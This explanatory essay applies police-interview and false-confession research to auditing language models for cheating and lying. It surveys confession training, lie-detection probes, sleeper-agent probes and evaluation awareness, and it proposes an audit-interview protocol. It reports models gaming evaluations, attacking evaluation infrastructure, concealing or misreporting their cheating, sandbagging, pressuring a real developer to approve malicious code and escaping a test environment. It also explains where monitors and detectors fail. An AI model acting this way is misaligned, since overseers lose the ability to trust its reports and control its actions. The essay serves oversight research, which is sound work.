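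Police in England and Wales adopted a different approach, called PEACE, in the early 1990s after a series of wrongful convictions. The name stands for planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. The interviewer explains the purpose of the interview, asks for an open account and only then challenges it with contradictory evidence. The aim is to gather information, whether or not the suspect confesses. In *Accusatorial and Information-Gathering Interrogation Methods* (2014), Meissner, Redlich and colleagues combined the available experiments and found that information-gathering interviews led to more true confessions and fewer false ones than accusatory interrogation.

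Interviewers can also choose when to reveal their evidence. Suppose the police have found a man's fingerprints on a briefcase from which someone stole a wallet. If they tell him at the start, he can say he moved the briefcase to look behind it. If they first ask what he did in the room and whether he touched anything, a guilty man may deny it and contradict the fingerprints, while an innocent man who moved the briefcase will probably mention it. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested this method in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006). When judging whether a suspect was lying, police trainees who had learned the method were right about 85% of the time, compared with 56% for untrained colleagues.

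An auditor with a log can ask the model for an account of the task, then ask which files it changed, and only then quote the line that records the edit in question. But an omission is harder to interpret in a model than in a human suspect, because models leave things out whenever they summarise. The auditor should therefore check how often the model leaves out harmless edits. If it mentions most of those but rarely mentions edits to the test files, careless summarising is unlikely to explain the omissions.

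### Confessing to something that never happened

Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, had 75 students type letters that another person read aloud. The experimenter warned them not to press the ALT key because it would crash the computer. A minute later the computer crashed by design, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key, though none of the students had.

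Some students typed quickly and others slowly. The person reading the letters worked for the experimenters and sometimes claimed to have seen the student press the key. Kassin and Kiechel then recorded whether the student signed a confession, what the student told a stranger outside the room, and whether the student could "remember" how it had happened.

| Condition | Signed | Told the stranger they had done it | Invented details |
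|---|---|---|---|
| Slow typing, no witness | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast typing, no witness | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow typing, false witness | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast typing, false witness | 100% | 65% | 35% |

Signing the confession shows compliance, but repeating it to a stranger is better evidence of belief, because the student had nothing to gain by doing so. A third of the slow typists who faced no witness signed, but none seemed to believe the confession. False evidence increased both compliance and belief. Its effect on belief was larger among the fast typists, who had less reason to trust their memory of which keys they had pressed.

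People can easily press the wrong key by accident, so these rates are weak evidence about confessions to deliberate acts. Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, accused students, only some of them guilty, of sharing answers on a problem they were supposed to solve alone. The last column of the table is calculated from their results and assumes that half of the accused are guilty.

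| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Confessions that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tactic | 46% | 6% | 88% |
| Offer of a deal | 72% | 14% | 84% |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 82% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 67% |

Using both tactics got nearly every guilty student to confess, but also made a confession much weaker evidence of guilt.

Some models make false confessions without any pressure. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested methods of detecting lies in language models. According to the paper's online summary, the researchers asked an ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about whether it had hidden goals, had learned to conceal them, or had gamed its evaluations. It falsely confessed on 17 to 27% of the questions, depending on the set. Llama is an old and fairly weak model, and it may just have been inclined to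 say "yes". Still, an auditor can't interpret an admission without knowing how often the same model admits to things it hasn't done. The most useful confessions contain details that were not in the accusation and that match the log.

### Models that cheated

AISI's study of cheating, published in July 2026, used cybersecurity tasks in which models search for a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. The models were supposed to hack, but only within set rules, and nobody prompted them to cheat. AISI names five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. A separate language model read their reasoning and actions and marked attempts to break the rules. It may have missed some, so AISI treats the counts as minimums.

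Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs, and the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for the answer. In one run, where a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert.

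The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating when AISI asked them about prohibited or suspicious actions, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The first result is about reporting an action and the second is about judging it. A model that replies "I searched for a published solution, which the task allowed" has accurately reported what it did but may have misunderstood the rules. If an auditor asks only "Did you cheat?", the same model can honestly answer "no". It is better to ask first what the model did and then, separately, whether the rules allowed it.

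A false or incomplete answer has at least three possible explanations, and each suggests a different check.

| Explanation | What happened | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | The model recognised the violation and left it out or denied it | Present the same action as another model's and see whether the model calls it a violation |
| Misunderstanding | The model took the action to be allowed | Give the rules and the proposed action in a fresh context and ask whether the action is allowed |
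| Failure to notice | The model didn't register the action as something to report | Show the model the relevant line of the log and ask again |

None of these checks is conclusive. A model might admit an action after seeing the log because it has only just noticed the action, or because denial has become pointless. The model's written reasoning can help. In some of AISI's runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, which makes a misunderstanding unlikely. If it later denied the action, concealment would be the natural explanation. More often the reasoning didn't mention cheating, which is compatible with all three explanations. This is particularly true for Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write for each action and rarely wrote any for the actions that broke the rules.

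Concealment may also look different in a model. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes models that oversell their work, seem abashed when someone points it out, and then do it again, so an apology from a model is no sign that it will behave differently next time. A model in a fresh context also has no earlier story to protect, so its denials may be less consistent than those of a guilty suspect, who has to maintain a story from one interview to the next.

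### Rewarding honest confessions

In ordinary training, admitting a shortcut can cost a model some of its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), which accompanied the paper *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, describes an attempt to remove that penalty:

1. The model completes a task, and its answer earns a reward in the usual way.
2. A new instruction asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about.
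3. Another model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the reward for the original answer.

A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. This resembles the deal that increased false confessions in Russano and colleagues' experiment. But the students in that experiment avoided trouble by confessing, whether or not they were guilty, while OpenAI's method is meant to reward accuracy. A false confession should therefore score badly, provided the judge can recognise it as false.

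The judge can be wrong about what happened. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that training should still favour honest confessions, because telling the truth is easier than constructing a convincing lie. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes them 50% of the time. Training will favour the trick. But if the judge accepts false confessions half the time and true ones more often, training will favour the true confession. A model that used the trick can point to it, which makes its confession easy to verify.

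OpenAI tested confessions with a judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and the model learned to print "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge became worse at spotting wrong answers as the model learned this trick. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed nearly 100% of the time when it had broken the rule.

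Barak and colleagues' argument is less persuasive for subtle misconduct. If a judge accepted 99% of confessions that left out a violation, but understood and accepted only 90% of those that truthfully explained it, training would favour leaving the violation out. Word counts are also unusually easy to check, since the model can reread its answer and count.

Across OpenAI's tests, which were designed to provoke bad behaviour in a version of GPT-5 Thinking, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it does not mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its violations. The model would have left 11% of its violations unconfessed if it broke its instructions in 40% of cases, and 44% if it broke them in 10% of cases.

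Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the training made it more likely to state that it had failed to meet an objective and less likely to say that it was unsure. False confessions were rare even before the training. Results improved on most tests but appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the prompt warned that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. Most of the missed confessions on that test were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Unlike the wrong answers, the motive may not have been in the transcript, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that a model can always report its motives.

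OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake, so there was little sign of concealment in these tests. But the tests pressured the model to misbehave, not to lie about it afterwards, so they can't show whether the training would overcome a strong reason to lie. The improvement may have come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty.

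A fixed list of objectives also limits what a confession can reveal. Barak and colleagues note that a model might answer the questions honestly and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. PEACE interviews begin with an open account partly for this reason.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tried a narrower kind of training, using only 770 examples. According to Chaurasia, Tan and Li in *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better*, the model answers a factual question, falsely half the time, and then truthfully reports whether it lied. The effect carried over to a very different situation, a longer task in which the model had instructions to pursue a hidden objective. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research, reports that under questioning, GPT-4.1 without this training revealed none of the hidden objectives' details, while the trained version revealed between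 28 and 100%, depending on the task. The training did not stop the model from pursuing the objective. Chaurasia and colleagues note that it also led the model to make more factual mistakes on questions like those in the training examples.

### Getting more truth from a dishonest model

Honesty elicitation means trying to make a model answer more truthfully. Anthropic's *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, published in November 2025, compared many such methods on 32 models or set-ups that produced different kinds of dishonesty. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. Further training on examples of honest answers unrelated to the tests raised this to 52%, and the best combination, which added suitable prompts, raised it to 65%.

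Most of those models were dishonest because researchers had made them so. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers to the study's 90 questions but sometimes gave correct ones, so they had at least some of the knowledge. Changing the prompt brought out more of it, as did general honesty training, but no method removed every false answer. Over ten answers to each question, one small Qwen model gave 26% of the facts on the researchers' list before the honesty training and 73% after it. The training examples didn't mention the censored subjects, so the model must already have had the information.

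A model can give more truthful answers without becoming more honest. Casademunt and colleagues found that training on ordinary conversations also made answers more truthful, as did filling the context with unrelated exchanges. They suggest that some of the best methods work by making it harder for the model to hide information. Psychologists have tried something similar with suspects, giving them extra mental work during an interview to make lies harder to maintain.

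### Judging an answer as if it were someone else's

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were false. They either presented the answer as another model's or asked the model directly, in the same conversation, whether it had made any inaccurate or biased statements.

When the answer appeared to come from another model, the censored models detected falsehoods almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which lacks that censorship. Asking the larger Qwen model directly about its own answers worked, though it made more false confessions. The smaller Qwen model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones, so an auditor who believed its confessions would have done worse than chance.

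Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found the same pattern with more kinds of lie. They recorded a model's answer to a neutral question, pressured it to answer differently, and then asked about the answer it gave under pressure. Models of every size tested were better at saying whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than whether they themselves had. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when asked about "you".

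The comparison isn't exact, because the simplest direct question required a one-letter answer, while the third-person version allowed an explanation and a score from 1 to 100. But the result is consistent with that of Casademunt and colleagues. An auditor can easily use the method by giving the log to the same model in a fresh context, attributing the actions to another system and asking whether they broke the rules. Unlike a human suspect, who would soon recognise the story, the model in the fresh context has no memory of the task, although it might still recognise its own style.

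This method tests the model's judgement of a transcript, so it works only if the transcript contains evidence of the misconduct. If a model followed a hidden cue but gave another reason for its answer, the transcript may not show the cue's influence, and then another copy of the model couldn't detect it.

### Whether test models are really lying

To measure how well a lie detector works, researchers need examples of models that are certainly lying. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples are hard to obtain. If developers train a model to say that the sky is green, the model may still represent the sky as blue and be lying, it may have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may have learned to produce the word "green" in response to the question without believing anything. A detector that doesn't flag the answer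 as a lie has failed only in the first case.

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive or hide something, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. The developers had usually checked only that a model behaved as intended. Results that seemed to show lie detectors succeeding or failing on these models are therefore hard to interpret.

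Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models and looked for better evidence of belief. One kind learned to treat every user as female but to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it used the feminine form *contente*. When asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender, even though it had written in its reasoning that the user was female. On new questions where gender mattered only indirectly, the two versions of this kind of model made the expected assumption 60% and 78% of the time. Another kind deliberately did badly at mathematics and mentioned this in its reasoning on 94% of new problems.

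This is much better evidence than a false statement alone, but to prove that a model is lying, researchers must find a way to reveal what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. The tests therefore leave out models whose beliefs researchers can't reveal, and the lies those models tell may be the ones that matter most to an auditor.

### What the detectors detect

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. One was a language model that read the tested model's reasoning and reply. The other three did not read the reasoning:

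- The Apollo probe looks for signs of deception in the activations while the model writes its reply.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads its activations at the word "yes" or "no".
- The third detector asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the reply and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of lies caught and the percentage of honest replies cleared. Guessing would score 50%.

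| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

All the detectors tended to work better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, but the three in the table lost much or all of their accuracy on trained lies. The model that read the reasoning still reached 82%, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

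The Apollo probe was more useful than its 52% suggests. Its AUC on trained lies was 0.75 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's. It still gave lies higher scores on average, but the cut-off for calling something a lie no longer suited these models. An auditor would need some confirmed lies from the model to correct the cut-off, and auditors usually don't have them.

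Hopkins and colleagues trained models to recognise their own lies, hoping to build a better detector. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, including sycophancy, false claims of inability and lies to protect a fictional employer. Training on half the kinds of lie raised the AUC on those kinds from 0.60 to 0.95. The AUC on the other half reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without this training. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that also lacked this training, reached 0.98 or more with simple prompts.

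Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the model may have no access to what caused its answer, in which case training can't teach it to report the cause. Second, some of the "lies" may be reflexes, which the paper compares, following Smith and Chughtai, to a stick insect misleading other animals without planning to. Third, the pressure may have changed what the model believed, as when it adopts the outlook of a character. In each case, a detector can do well on familiar examples by learning their surface features, such as a sycophantic reply's agreement with the user. A detector trained on one false claim of inability did transfer to another, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging.

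Uncertain labels add to the difficulty. When GPT-5 reviewed the examples with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. Many answers labeled sycophantic had probably changed by chance. Shift scores have the same problem when nobody measures how often answers change without pressure.

### Reading activations

Police interviewers cannot observe the process that produces a suspect's answer. A polygraph records signs of arousal, such as sweating and a faster pulse, which a frightened innocent person may also show. An auditor with access to a model's activations can record the computation, repeat it exactly and look for a pattern associated with lying. The auditor does not need to ask a question, which avoids the effects of wording.

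The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations at one layer of the network, and training sets the w's and b to separate two sets of examples. Casademunt and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of examples with the same reply, such as the correct statement that the blue whale is the largest mammal. In one example the user had asked for accurate information, and in the other for false information. The probe also detected many of the censored models' false answers. It did about as well as asking the model to judge the answer in the smaller model, and worse in the larger one.

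Probes can sometimes detect bad behaviour before it happens. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes models trained to behave normally until a particular cue appeared, then write unsafe code or insult the user. A probe trained on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" could predict whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour. Anthropic left open whether this would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it.

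The main difficulty is knowing what a probe has learned to recognise. It might respond to role-play, an unusual topic or an instruction to say something false, rather than to deception. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, a report on a lie-detection contest, found that each of five linear probes scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar set of examples. In Anthropic's comparison of methods, probes did worse than asking a model to classify its own statements, which had an AUC of 0.82. The best method, which put the same question to a model with extra honesty training, reached 0.88.

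Even a fairly accurate probe produces many false alarms when lies are rare. The Apollo probe's developers reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found an apparent error in how the released code set the cut-off, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught to 73%. If an auditor applied the corrected probe to 100,000 replies, of which 100 were lies, it would flag about 73 lies and 999 honest replies, so only about 7% of the flagged replies would be lies. The probe could still help the auditor decide which transcripts to read first.

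*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that reading a model's internal representations is more promising than watching its outputs alone. Developers could also train a model by penalising replies that a detector flags. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), also from FAR.AI, found that this can make the model more honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method. If a developer has trained a model against a detector, a clean result from that detector is weak evidence of honesty, and the auditor should use one that played no part in the training.

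## The questioner's expectations and the design of an audit interview

An auditor who asks about the test files usually suspects something already. Interviewer bias is the tendency to ask for details that would confirm one's hypothesis, skip questions that might contradict it, and read unclear answers as support. This bias often produces leading wording, repeated questions and criticism of a witness's answers, because interviewers who are sure what happened think they are helping the witness say it.

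### Interviewers with a wrong idea

Hritz and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Bruck and others, who staged a surprise birthday party for a research assistant at a preschool. Ninety children attended in groups of three. Another 30 heard that it was the assistant's birthday but only coloured a picture with her. Graduate students trained in interviewing children then questioned four children each, having been told only to find out what had happened. The first three children had been at the party and the fourth had not.

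Of the children who had only coloured, 60% made false claims about attending a birthday party. Even when a child had correctly denied attending, 84% of the interviewers reported several weeks later that all the children had said they were at the party. The interviewers' expectations had distorted their own reports as well as the children's.

The 84% comes from only about a dozen interviewers, because most of the 30 colouring children made a false claim. The colouring child was also always interviewed last and knew about the birthday, so some of these children might have mentioned a party to any interviewer. Interviewing some colouring children first would have provided a useful comparison. Still, nobody gave the interviewers a hypothesis, and they seem to have formed one after hearing three similar accounts.

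In *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports*, Leichtman and Ceci (1995) studied how biased interviews affect young children. A stranger called Sam Stone visited 176 children aged three to six, and interviewers questioned them repeatedly afterwards. Some children were told before the visit that he was clumsy, some heard false suggestions during the interviews about what he had done, some heard both, and a control group heard neither. For example, interviewers reminded children of the time Sam ripped a book and asked whether he had meant to, though he had ripped nothing. According to *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion*, the three- and four-year-olds produced many more false memories fitting the stereotype than the older children did.

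The experimenters in the Sam Stone study decided which children would hear suggestions, so the study measures the harm that biased questions do, while the party experiment is evidence that an interviewer's belief can produce the bias. Adults who watched recordings of three of the Sam Stone children rated the only one who had told the truth as the least credible. An interviewer therefore probably can't count on noticing afterwards that an account is inaccurate.

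Psychologists recommend that the officer running a lineup not know which person is the suspect. An officer who knows might ask a witness who picks someone else to look again, or record a hesitant "maybe number three" as an identification when number three is the suspect. An officer who doesn't know can't favor the suspect in these ways, and can't tell the witness that they chose the suspect, the remark that raised witnesses' confidence in Wells and Bradfield's experiment. If every available officer knows who the suspect is, the police can put the photographs in shuffled folders so that the officer can't see which photograph the witness is looking at.

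### The same problem in audits

There is less evidence about auditors of language models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who posts as peralice describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with tempting shortcuts. The model cheated so rarely that it seemed "almost unbelievably honest". When an automated grader marked some runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them, found the model's account convincing and suspected bugs in the grader. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code and the grader's verdict was correct. The case illustrates that an auditor can also be biased towards innocence, though it is a single anecdote and the model's false account probably misled peralice as much as peralice's expectations did.

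Developers also use models to audit other models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a procedure in which an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. One score is for whether the audited model treated the situation as a test and let that affect its behavior, so the judge receives that hypothesis with every transcript.

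Nobody seems to have tested whether a judge finds more of whatever its instructions mention. This probably happens sometimes, because models shift their answers toward a user's stated opinion, and "find evidence that this model cheated" comes close to stating one. An experimenter could easily repeat the party experiment by showing a judge three transcripts of runs that edited the test files, followed in the same conversation by a transcript of a run that didn't. The judge's verdict on the last transcript could then be compared with its verdict on the same transcript in a fresh context.

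Researchers can at least check a judge against cases they have settled themselves. In the cheating study, AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cheating attempts it missed by running it on ones that people had identified by hand. If those people overlooked some kind of cheating, the test can't show whether the monitor misses it too.

### Guessing what the test is for

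The person answering has expectations too. In 1962, the psychologist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that let participants infer what an experimenter hopes to find. Orne had looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave participants sheets of sums and had them tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. Many went on for hours and typically explained that the task must be a test of endurance or something similar. Nobody had asked them a leading question, but they knew they were in an experiment, guessed its purpose and tried to be good participants.

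The closest equivalent in models is evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognizes that it may be in a test, whether or not it says so. Evaluation awareness is now common. In 96% of runs of one test covered by AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts.

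The 96% is for one model in one test, and a model that considers a possibility may not believe it or act on it. The news site Forkast reports much lower figures from the testing organisation Apollo Research, which found stated awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. A low figure can also mean that a model recognises tests without saying so.

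A model's assumption about the purpose of a test may matter more than whether it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Orne's participants were also responding to a guess about the experiment's purpose.

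In peralice's experiment, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour" cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The line also hints at the objective, since a model told that its behaviour is being measured can guess that shortcuts count against it, so the apparent contradiction with Hsu and Arnesen's result may not be real. The experiment used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

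Other evidence suggests that awareness can make models behave better. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that reducing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness decreased it. For Mythos 5.2, the judge linked awareness to a specific choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how much these choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

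A witness talking to the police may guess which answer the officer wants, but rarely doubts that the crime happened or that someone could go to prison. Many of the situations used to train and test a language model are artificial, so it has good reason to doubt that the events it is asked about are real or that its answers have consequences. In this respect, the students who watched Loftus and Palmer's films are a better comparison than a real witness, since they knew they were in an experiment.

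Doubting that a situation is real can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

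Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation is simulated. As with any other stated reason, the model may not have acted on it. Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement.

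Making tests from real use can reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes running the new model on real conversations with identifying details removed. An auditor could likewise add questions to the end of a real task. The task would then contain no sign of a test, but the questions still might, since ordinary users rarely ask a model to list every file it touched.

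### An audit interview, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model edited the test files in a set of runs whose logs are incomplete. Other runs of the same kind have full logs. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model to describe everything it did, before asking anything else, because any later question could supply a detail.
2. Ask "Did you edit the test files?" instead of "Why did you edit the test files?", so that the model can answer without accepting an accusation.
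3. Ask "Did you leave the test files alone?" as well, because a model that says yes to both questions is responding to the wording.
4. Put each of these closed questions in its own fresh context, with the same record of the task, and repeat it, so that answers can't influence one another and chance averages out.
5. Include control runs whose full logs show what happened, because an admission is worth little if innocent runs produce admissions too.
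6. Have people or models who don't know which runs are under suspicion ask the questions and score the replies, so that a hypothesis can't affect either.
7. Publish every prompt and reply, including those that led nowhere, so that others can look for leading questions.

The first step works only if the open question comes first, as it does in the NICHD protocol for child interviews. Hritz and colleagues describe an experiment in which parents gave children misleading information about an event before the children recalled it freely, and 21% of the children's statements contained false details from their parents. If a user has already accused the model, the auditor should remove the accusation from the context before asking for an account.

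Control runs are useful only if the model treats them like the runs in question. If they look artificial, the model may admit more, or less, than it would after real work. The auditor should therefore take both sets of runs from the same source and hide the log entries that settle the answer, so that the records given to the model are equally incomplete. Tests of audit methods also depend on known answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying degrees of unfairness, which let them score how closely simulated auditors estimated each classifier's unfairness.

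The auditor can also use control runs to measure demand characteristics. Following Hsu and Arnesen, the auditor would tell some copies of the model the true purpose of the interview, give others a false one, and tell the rest nothing about it. If the rate of admissions differs greatly between the three groups, the model's answers depend partly on the apparent purpose of the interview.

Blinded interviewers can still pick up a hypothesis from earlier interviews, as those in the party experiment did from the first three children. The auditor should therefore shuffle guilty and innocent runs together, and a model that scores the replies should see each in a fresh context. Human scorers can't forget earlier cases, but several can divide the work so that nobody sees a long series. Software that asks fixed questions prevents improvised hints, though whoever wrote the questions may have had a hypothesis.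 Hritz and colleagues recommend that interviewers test alternative explanations. The auditor could ask, just as neutrally, whether another program changed the files or the user requested the change.

The argument for publishing the prompts is much the same as the argument for recording interviews with children. In *State of New Jersey v. Michaels*, a case about alleged abuse at the Wee Care nursery, nobody had recorded the first interviews with the children. A brief to the court, reproduced in Famous Trials' *Amicus Brief for the Case of State of New Jersey v. Michaels*, argued that without those recordings nobody could ever reach a firm conclusion about whether abuse had occurred, because "the primary evidence has been destroyed".

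Software can record every word of an audit, but outsiders may never see the record. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Fixing the questions in advance can stop investigators from searching for an answer they prefer, but it can also prevent them from following up on unexpected findings.

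Published prompts may end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise the interview. It therefore seems sensible to publish the prompts after the audit is over and write new questions for the next one.

### What an admission is worth

Control runs give the auditor two rates, the share of guilty runs that produce an admission and the share of innocent runs that do. The strength of an admission as evidence is the ratio between them, called the likelihood ratio:

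likelihood ratio = P(admission, given guilt) / P(admission, given innocence)

Multiplying the odds of guilt before the interview by this ratio gives the odds after an admission. In an invented example, a leading question draws admissions in 70% of guilty runs and 40% of innocent ones, while a neutral question draws them in 50% and 5%. The table applies both questions to 1,000 runs, of which 100 are guilty.

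| | Leading question | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions from the 100 guilty runs | 70 | 50 |
| Admissions from the 900 innocent runs | 360 | 45 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.75 | 10 |
| Chance that a run with an admission is guilty | 70 of 430 (16%) | 50 of 95 (53%) |
| Chance that a run with a denial is guilty | 30 of 570 (5.3%) | 50 of 905 (5.5%) |

The leading question produces 20 more true admissions and 315 more false ones, so each admission is much weaker evidence. In this example, it makes almost no difference to how convincing a denial is. A model that denies an accusation under pressure seems more likely to be innocent, but the leading question also makes many innocent runs confess, which removes them from the denials.

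Even with the neutral question, an admission is only slightly more likely to be true than false, because so few runs are guilty. If half the runs were guilty, an admission would have a 91% chance of being true with the neutral question and a 64% chance with the leading one.

The rate of false admissions needs careful measurement. Suppose the auditor questions 200 innocent control runs and gets ten admissions. The estimated rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. If it is 9%, the likelihood ratio falls to about 5.6 and only 38% of admissions are true.

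An auditor who asks twice can multiply the ratios only if the two answers are independent. Two admissions would then have a ratio of 100, and the chance of guilt would be 92%. But a model that misreads an ambiguous record once will probably misread it again in a fresh context. If 40% of guilty runs and 4% of innocent ones produce two admissions, the ratio is still 10 and the second admission adds no evidence. The auditor can measure the ratio for two admissions by asking twice in the control runs as well.

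Critics of research on children's suggestibility have objected that it gives too little weight to the danger of missing real abuse. An auditor looking for serious misconduct might similarly prefer the leading question, because it misses 30 guilty runs instead of 50. The auditor would then have to investigate all 430 admissions to find 70 guilty runs. With the neutral question, the auditor would find 50 guilty runs among 95 admissions. Finding another 20 by picking at random from the denials would take about 360 more investigations, for a total of roughly 455. The leading question would therefore save about 25 investigations, but only for an auditor prepared to do more than 400.
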